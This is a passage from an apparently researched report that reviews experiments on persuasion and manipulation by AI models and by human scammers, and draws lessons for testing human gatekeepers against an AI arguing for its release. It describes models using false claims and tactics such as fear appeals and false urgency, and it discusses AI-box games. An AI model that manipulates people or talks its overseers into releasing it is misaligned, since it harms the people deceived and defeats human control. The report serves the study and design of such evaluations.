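| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

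Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, which suggests that false claims helped too. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This agrees with the research on lie detection, although here people were judging factual claims about public policy and could not see or hear the speaker.

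In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

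These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations, the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

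The experiments are strong evidence about persuasion by text, but they did not test whether people would act against their own interests. Participants read arguments for real policies and gave to a real charity. The human persuaders also worked in an unfamiliar medium, since canvassers normally speak to people face to face. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could paste in prepared answers as a scammer with a script would.

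### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

AI developers have begun to test for manipulation more directly. Google DeepMind defines it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

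Each participant considered a question about public policy, investment or health. In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then learned more by chatting with the model or, in the control group, by reading a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both chat groups. In one, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they told it not to deceive the participant or invent information. Afterwards, participants could take an action such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and could also give up part of a bonus payment. At the end, the researchers explained that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

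| Subject | Effect on opinions, compared with cards | Agreed to a further step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Larger in both chat groups | More often in both chat groups (signing a petition) | No clear difference |
| Investment | Larger in both chat groups | No clear difference (seeing a financial adviser) | More often in both chat groups |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference (seeing a health adviser) | No clear difference |

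The model therefore clearly affected what people did with their money in only one of the three subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting may have helped people understand the details of the investment task better than the cards did, in which case some of the effect was not manipulation. Moving money from one fund to the other was not necessarily a mistake either, because the scenario presented both funds as genuine.

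In the conversations about public policy, a second AI model found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had asked the persuading model to use them, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. The higher rate made no detectable difference to opinions, petitions or donations. Participants who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. The model may have used these appeals when participants were already resisting, so this result does not necessarily mean that they backfire.

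The results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their existing views about policy and health, but more likely to sign up for a further step or commit money. A model may therefore change more opinions in one population than in another, yet get fewer people to act.

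### Did participants' knowledge or education matter?

None of these researchers give their main results separately for people with high and low scores on a cognitive test. Hackenburg and colleagues come closest. They examined 14 characteristics of their participants and found that only two reliably changed the AI's lead over human persuaders, namely how much people agreed with the position at the start and how much they knew about the issue. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show whether knowledgeable people were harder to persuade overall.

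Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their understanding of AI but focused on differences between subjects and countries. Francia and colleagues' survey of American workers found no reliable effect of age, gender, previous exposure to phishing or confidence in spotting it. Confidence was unlikely to distinguish people well, since 93 percent said they were somewhat or very confident.

Most of the 22 people who chatted with an AI for a week had a bachelor's or master's degree, so a comparison by education would have meant little. One of the 12 people who clicked in the California trial was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the payment.

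### Comparing opinions, trust, clicks and payments

The experiments measured very different things, so a higher percentage in one does not mean that its persuader was more effective.

| Outcome | Experiment | Result | Cost to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues | AI raised agreement by about 13 points out of 100 | None |
| Reported trust | Gressel and colleagues | Higher for the AI than for the human | None |
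| Intention to click | Francia and colleagues, 180 workers | 37 percent of emails | None |
| Click | Heiding and Lermen | 11 percent of people, 4.5 percent of emails | A possible security risk, as far as they knew |
| Installed app | Gressel and colleagues | 46 percent for the AI, 18 percent for the human | A few minutes and a possible security risk |
| Payment | Hackenburg and colleagues | AI raised donations by about 21 pence | Part of a £1 bonus |

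The largest gap is between what people said they would do and what they did. Workers in the survey said they would open the link in 37 percent of emails, while the older volunteers clicked on 4.5 percent. Other differences must explain some of this gap, because the survey emails contained more personal details and the volunteers had to notice an email before they could click on it. But the workers also knew that the emails were fake and that opening a link would have no consequences, so their answers are more useful for comparing emails than for predicting clicks.

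A changed opinion is also a poor predictor of behaviour. In Google DeepMind's policy experiment, the model shifted opinions and won signatures but did not clearly increase donations. Hackenburg and colleagues had previously found that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, so they used a different strategy for their donation experiment, telling the AI to focus on what each donation would achieve.

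Trust should be more closely linked to compliance, since scammers spend weeks building it. In the seven-day experiment, the AI did better on both trust and compliance, but these are group averages. To show that trust led to compliance, the researchers would have to find that the people who trusted a partner most were also the most likely to install that partner's app. Even then, they might have installed it because the app itself appealed to them.

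Installing an app is the outcome closest to a step in a real romance-baiting scam, where the victim often installs a trading app before sending money. But many people install free apps without much thought and can delete them a minute later. The Save the Children donations involved real money, but participants had only just been offered it and knew where it was going. Giving away 20 or 30 pence of a bonus is much easier than sending a stranger £500 from savings.

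The timing of the measurement also matters. An opinion that fades within ten months has little lasting effect unless the person acts on it before then. A scammer needs the effect to last only until the transfer goes through, because the payment can be permanent even if the victim changes their mind the next morning.

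## What does fraud research imply for these tests?

Scammers talk people out of their savings every day, so fraud is evidence about persuasion by text at stakes that no experiment can match. The argument from fraud has three steps:

1. Some people lose their savings to strangers who only write to them.
2. Some of these people have high cognitive ability.
3. High cognitive ability therefore does not guarantee that a person will resist manipulation through a text channel.

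A single able person who yields is enough to refute a guarantee, so the conclusion follows if the two premises are true.

### Which steps the evidence supports

Many people lose money to strangers who write to them. *Love as Bait*, a review of research on online romance scams, puts American losses for 2024 at $697.3 million among nearly 59,000 people, an average of about $11,800 each.

It is harder to say how many of these victims had only written messages to go on. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and at least three-quarters described tools such as face-swapping software for brief video calls. Victims of romance-baiting scams also see a fake trading site, and scammers often let them withdraw real money early on to make the site convincing. The text-only premise is safest for advance-fee fraud, which a scammer can carry out entirely by letter or email.

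The evidence that some of these victims are highly able is also indirect, because none of the three studies here measured the ability of people who had lost their savings through text alone. Whitty's British romance scam victims were better educated than other people, but they took no test of ability. The Chicago researchers did test ability, but their fake government agent spoke to people by phone. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* comes closer, because it links lower cognition to vulnerability to simulated phishing emails, but responding to an email is very different from handing over savings.

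But such people almost certainly exist. If ability made no difference, 10 percent of the 59,000 romance scam victims would be in the top tenth for cognitive ability. Even if only 1 percent were, that would be about 590 people in one country in one year, and it is enough for the argument if one of them dealt with the scammer only in writing.

The conclusion is also limited. The studies of older adults suggest that ability still helps moderately. The conclusion doesn't imply that for every person there is a message that would work, because someone who has never paid a scammer may be very hard to fool or may just have been lucky. It also can't be used to predict how likely a particular person is to yield in a particular test.

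The argument does rule out confidence based on intelligence alone. Yudkowsky aimed his AI-box games at people who could not imagine how an AI might persuade them to release it. Nearly all the victims of Japanese phone scams had been similarly confident that they would not be fooled.

### Scammers choose their victims

A scammer can write to a million people and pursue the few who respond, while a persuader in a test can only try the participants. If 1 person in 10,000 would pay, the scammer's million recipients include about 100 potential victims. A persuader who faces ten people picked at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of meeting even one. Mass-mailed fraud could therefore be very profitable even if the same methods failed in nearly every test.

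This objection is right about cold emails, but Herley's figure of 1 in 10,000 is a guess about strangers who receive an implausible letter. Compliance can be far more common among people who have agreed to talk. In the seven-day experiment, neither partner chose the participants, and about ten of the 22 installed the AI's app. Hackenburg and colleagues also assigned people to persuaders at random. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after chatting with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after chatting with humans, depending on the group.

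These participants were still self-selected, because they had signed up for a study that required them to chat. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such long conversations are hard to reproduce without paying people to take part. A gatekeeper whose job is to read an AI's messages is in a similar position, because they can't delete the first message and move on, as most of a scammer's targets do. But unlike a scammer, who selects for susceptible people, an employer can choose gatekeepers for their resistance.

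### Victims do not know that they face a deceiver

Most scam victims think they are dealing with a lottery official or a future spouse, while a gatekeeper knows from the start that the other party may try to manipulate them. That knowledge is a large advantage if Levine is right that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. The trials of forewarning also suggest that a timely warning helps.

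Some victims still carry on after a warning. According to *Romance Scams*, most victims in one set of interviews were more upset about losing the relationship than the money. *Financial frauds’ victim profiles in developing countries* has a separate category for people who struggle to believe that it was a scam.

A gatekeeper who accepts a warning is more like the woman who sent money to "Donnie" than like a victim who rejects a warning, because she did not really believe in him and paid anyway. But she had fallen in love before she had reason to doubt him, while a gatekeeper is warned before the first message. To apply the lesson to gatekeepers, researchers would need to know what happens when people accept a warning and then talk to the persuader for weeks. Neither the victims' accounts nor the forewarning trials cover that case.

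### Gatekeepers have rules and colleagues

Unlike a scam victim, who usually decides alone what to do with their own money, a gatekeeper has an instruction to refuse and can ask somebody else before acting. Rules seem to help some people, including the Dutch near-victims who said a personal rule saved them.

Rules and colleagues do not always protect people from phishing at work. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 4,729 of 14,733 employees (32 percent) clicked on at least one link or attachment when their company sent them up to eight fake emails over 15 months. They had colleagues they could have asked, but a phishing email looks like routine business, so many of them probably did not realise that any rule applied. Someone openly asked to do something forbidden is in a stronger position, because it is clearer that a rule applies.

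Colleagues can help only if the gatekeeper consults them. Most of the Victorian victims told nobody before paying, and consultation was rare even among the Dutch near-victims in *In their own words*. One of those near-victims rang his bank and got the transaction stopped. An employer can make consultation mandatory by requiring a second person to approve the decision, though this helps less if the same message would persuade both people.

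### Longer contact and more skilled persuaders

The comparison with fraud can also understate the risk. Romance scammers may write for months, and a gatekeeper who holds out for two hours might still give in after six weeks. More time builds trust but also gives the persuader more chances to make a mistake.

An AI may also be more persuasive than a human scammer. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders in their first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. But none of these people was a professional scammer, and they were arguing about public policy. The AI also lost its advantage when it had to write at human length and speed, so a channel that limits message length might remove much of the difference.

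These points are reasons not to be very reassured when everyone passes a short test, but they aren't evidence that anyone would fail a longer test or one with a better persuader.

### Design choices that decide what a test can show

The table compares a typical romance-baiting scam with the AI-box games and the seven-day experiment.

| | Romance-baiting scam | AI-box role-play | Seven-day controlled trial |
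|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | People who reply and survive the scammers' screening | A handful of volunteers | 22 volunteers who completed the study |
| What they know | Nothing about the deception | That the other player will try to persuade them | That they are in a study, but not that one partner is an AI |
| Duration | Weeks or months | About two hours | Seven days |
| Outside advice | Available, but victims often keep quiet | A private chat between two players | Ordinary life continues between chats |
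| Stakes | Savings | A few dollars | Installing a free app |
| Attempts | Repeated requests to many people | One session per game | One request from each partner |
| Outcome | Money sent | A message conceding the game | App installed, plus ratings of trust |

Gressel and colleagues recruited from a university community and argue that their participants probably knew more about technology than typical scam victims. If so, other people might be easier to fool. But people who volunteer for a study of online relationships may also be unusually willing to befriend strangers, in which case other people might be harder to fool. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that people who would never sign up for conversations like those in their study may respond differently.

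Researchers who want natural behaviour have to avoid forewarning participants, so they hide the purpose of the study. Participants in the phishing study of older age and cognition were told that it was about how well they "understand themselves and others", with no mention of the fake emails. Hiding the purpose can leave participants deceived for longer than planned. In the Chicago experiment, Yu and colleagues intended to explain the deception afterwards, but the pandemic disrupted this, and they were still doing so when they published the results almost two years later.

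Researchers testing gatekeepers don't need to hide the test's purpose, since real gatekeepers would know what they were guarding against. The most useful design would warn a random half of the participants and compare them with the rest. This would measure how much the warning protects people, which is the main point in dispute when fraud research is applied to gatekeepers.

**Duration.** Gressel and colleagues stopped at seven days partly because they did not want participants to become attached to an invented person. Some did anyway. One called the AI "almost addictive", and another wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". A study could measure how much the week of conversation adds by making the request on the first day for some participants and on the seventh for others.

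In Google DeepMind's policy task, Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the charities were fictitious. This also removed one of the best defences against fraud, checking a claim independently. The results may therefore overstate what the model could achieve with people who are free to look things up. A test could give a random half of the participants access to a search engine or a colleague, and record how many use it.

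**Stakes.** In DeepMind's experiment, American participants could give up a bonus of only $3 in the policy task and $1 in the investment task. People are presumably more willing to risk small sums than their savings, so the compliance rate in these tasks probably overstates how many people would comply with something important at risk. Researchers could measure how quickly compliance falls as the stakes rise by varying the bonus between participants, but they would still have to guess what happens above the largest amount they can ethically use.

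A test that allows one attempt provides little evidence of how people would respond to a persuader who can keep trying. If a person has a 5 percent chance of yielding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of yielding at least once is 23 percent after five attempts and 64 percent after 20. But people may learn from each attempt or become annoyed, which would change those odds, so researchers need to observe repeated attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

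**Compliance and belief.** Asking people whether a persuader manipulated them is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Some victims of fake charities and illegal lotteries learn of the fraud only when the authorities contact them. In the Chicago study, 6.7 percent of the people who engaged without scepticism had reported being a victim of fraud, compared with 12.6 percent of the sceptics. That difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that past reports identify the people most at risk.

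An action can be ambiguous too. In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), an anonymous critic objected that a win in Yudkowsky's game shows only that he persuaded somebody to post a message saying they had let him out. A gatekeeper might type that message and still refuse to release a real AI. The outcome needs to be something participants would be reluctant to do even if it weren't part of a test.

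Akbulut and colleagues also count a model's manipulative tactics as one kind of harm and changes in a person's beliefs or behaviour as another, because manipulation can wrong somebody by bypassing their judgement even if it fails. A count of manipulative messages is useful to a developer, but it does not measure how susceptible people are.

Some people will install an app or give away a dollar without any manipulation, so a test needs a comparison group that gets the same request without the persuasion. The choice of comparison can change the result. DeepMind's control cards were also one-sided, so the experiment measured only the conversation's effect beyond that of the cards. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health task, perhaps because they contained purported quotes from ordinary people who had tried the supplements. That may be one reason the model seemed less effective there.

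### What 20 failures can rule out

Suppose that a persuader tries to manipulate 20 people, once each, and all 20 resist. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above it. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for the equivalent problem in medicine, a small trial in which no patient suffers a side effect. If nobody in n independent trials yields, the upper limit on the true rate is

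Upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the risk of error the researcher accepts, which is 0.05 for a 95 percent limit. For 20 trials, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. If the true rate were 14 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 20 people would resist (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. Likewise, a small test in which no one is persuaded doesn't show that a persuader is harmless. To show with 95 percent confidence that a persuader's success rate is below 5 percent, a test would need 59 people in a row to resist. It would need 299 to show a rate below 1 percent, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

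The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that everyone has the same chance of yielding or is a random draw from the same population. Suppose the 20 trials involved only four people, with five attempts on each. If each person always responds the same way, the researchers have tested only four independent cases, and the upper limit rises to 53 percent. If one such person took part in all 20 trials, the limit is 95 percent, and the researchers would learn almost nothing about anyone else.

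Trials can also depend on one another because they share a persuader. Twenty people may all resist because the persuader used the same weak argument every time, and the result is then little evidence of how they would respond to a different argument. A persuader who learns from each failure may also do better on the twenty-first attempt than on the first. The limit applies to similar people facing the same persuader under the same conditions.

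### Ten people with a 5 percent chance each

Now suppose that ten people guard the same thing, and that a persuader succeeds if any one of them yields. If each has a 5 percent chance of yielding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one yields is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Each person looks reliable, but the group fails two times in five. This partly answers the objection that a test has fixed participants while a scammer can search among millions, because even a small group gives a persuader some choice of target if any member can act alone.

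The answer changes if the ten people's responses are related, which could happen if they all see the same message, work under the same pressure or influence one another. In each row of the table, every person still has a 5 percent chance of yielding.

| How the responses are related | At least one of ten yields | Two particular people both yield |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one person yields | 50% | 0% |
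| Independent | 40% | 0.25% |
| One message in ten persuades each person half the time, and the rest persuade nobody | 10% | 2.5% |
| All ten always respond alike | 5% | 5% |

When people tend to yield together, the group is less likely to have any failure, but a failure is more likely to involve several people. Which effect matters more depends on how the group makes decisions. If any member can act alone, one person yielding is enough for the group to fail, so independence makes the group less safe. If two people must agree, independence makes it safer. A second approver cuts the risk from 5 percent to 0.25 percent when people yield independently, but only to 2.5 percent with the occasional powerful message in the third row.

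Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by testing people one at a time. They would need to send the same message to several people and see whether those people fall for it together more often than chance would predict.

### What a more informative test would report

Researchers should publish the spread of individual results as well as the average, including how many people never yielded, how many yielded once and how many did so repeatedly. If a conversation shifts opinions by 13 points on average, everyone may have moved by 13 points, or one person in five may have moved by 65 and the others not at all. A gatekeeping system could probably cope with the first result but might fail under the second.

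The report of a good test would also contain:

- the number of people invited, enrolled and finished, with the compliance rate calculated both with and without those who dropped out;
- what participants knew about the persuader, and whether they could check claims or consult anyone;
- the number of attempts on each person, and the attempt on which each person yielded;
- the compliance rate among people who received the same request without the persuasion;
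- the range of rates that the data cannot rule out, especially if nobody yielded.

Someone independent should also be able to check what happened. Publishing transcripts may not be enough, since one commenter told the anonymous critic that even a published AI-box transcript could be faked. An outside observer who ran the sessions could confirm the outcome while keeping sensitive material private.

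To learn whether intelligence protects people, researchers would have to test participants' cognitive ability before the persuasion begins, then report compliance at each level of ability. They should measure knowledge of scams and of the persuader's likely tactics separately, because knowledge and ability may have different effects. The sample would need to be much larger than in the seven-day experiment. If 20 percent of the lower-ability half complied and 10 percent of the higher-ability half did, a study would need about 400 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

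### Why intelligence alone is a poor screen

The Chicago experiment allows a rough estimate of how far an organisation could avoid these problems by choosing gatekeepers who do well on an intelligence test. Among the people who talked to the fake agent, those who engaged without scepticism had an average cognitive score of 0.01 (standard deviation 0.8), and the sceptics had an average of 0.19 (standard deviation 0.6). The estimate assumes that both groups' scores follow a normal distribution and that the organisation admits only people who score above zero, roughly the average for all participants.

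This rule would exclude about half of the unsceptical people, but also 38 percent of the sceptics. The organisation would turn away more than two-fifths of its candidates, and the share who engaged without scepticism would fall only from 52 percent to 47 percent among those accepted.

Even with the stronger link found in questionnaires, screening for cognition would help but leave a substantial risk. If an organisation chose a team of ten only from people above the median in cognition, each member would have about a 6 percent chance of being in the most susceptible tenth, instead of 10 percent. The chance of the team including at least one such person would fall from 65 percent to about 46 percent.

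Both estimates come from older adults, some of whom had cognitive impairment. Screening would probably be less useful among working professionals, whose scores are likely to be closer together. It would also miss other characteristics that may matter. In a study by Judges and colleagues, fraud victims were less conscientious than non-victims and scored lower on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and modesty.

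No other single measure is ready to replace intelligence. *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility* (DeLiema and Sur, 2022) used data from the Rush project to simulate changes in older people's lives. In the simulation, raising psychological well-being reduced susceptibility more than raising financial and health literacy did. But when Yu and colleagues observed people from the same project, the sceptical and unsceptical groups barely differed in average well-being, loneliness or trust.

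Testing how candidates respond to realistic scam attempts would be more direct than testing their intelligence, but it would also miss some people at risk. In the American university's phishing campaigns, 9 percent of the staff who ignored one email clicked on the next, so an employer that kept only the people who passed one test would keep some who would fail another.
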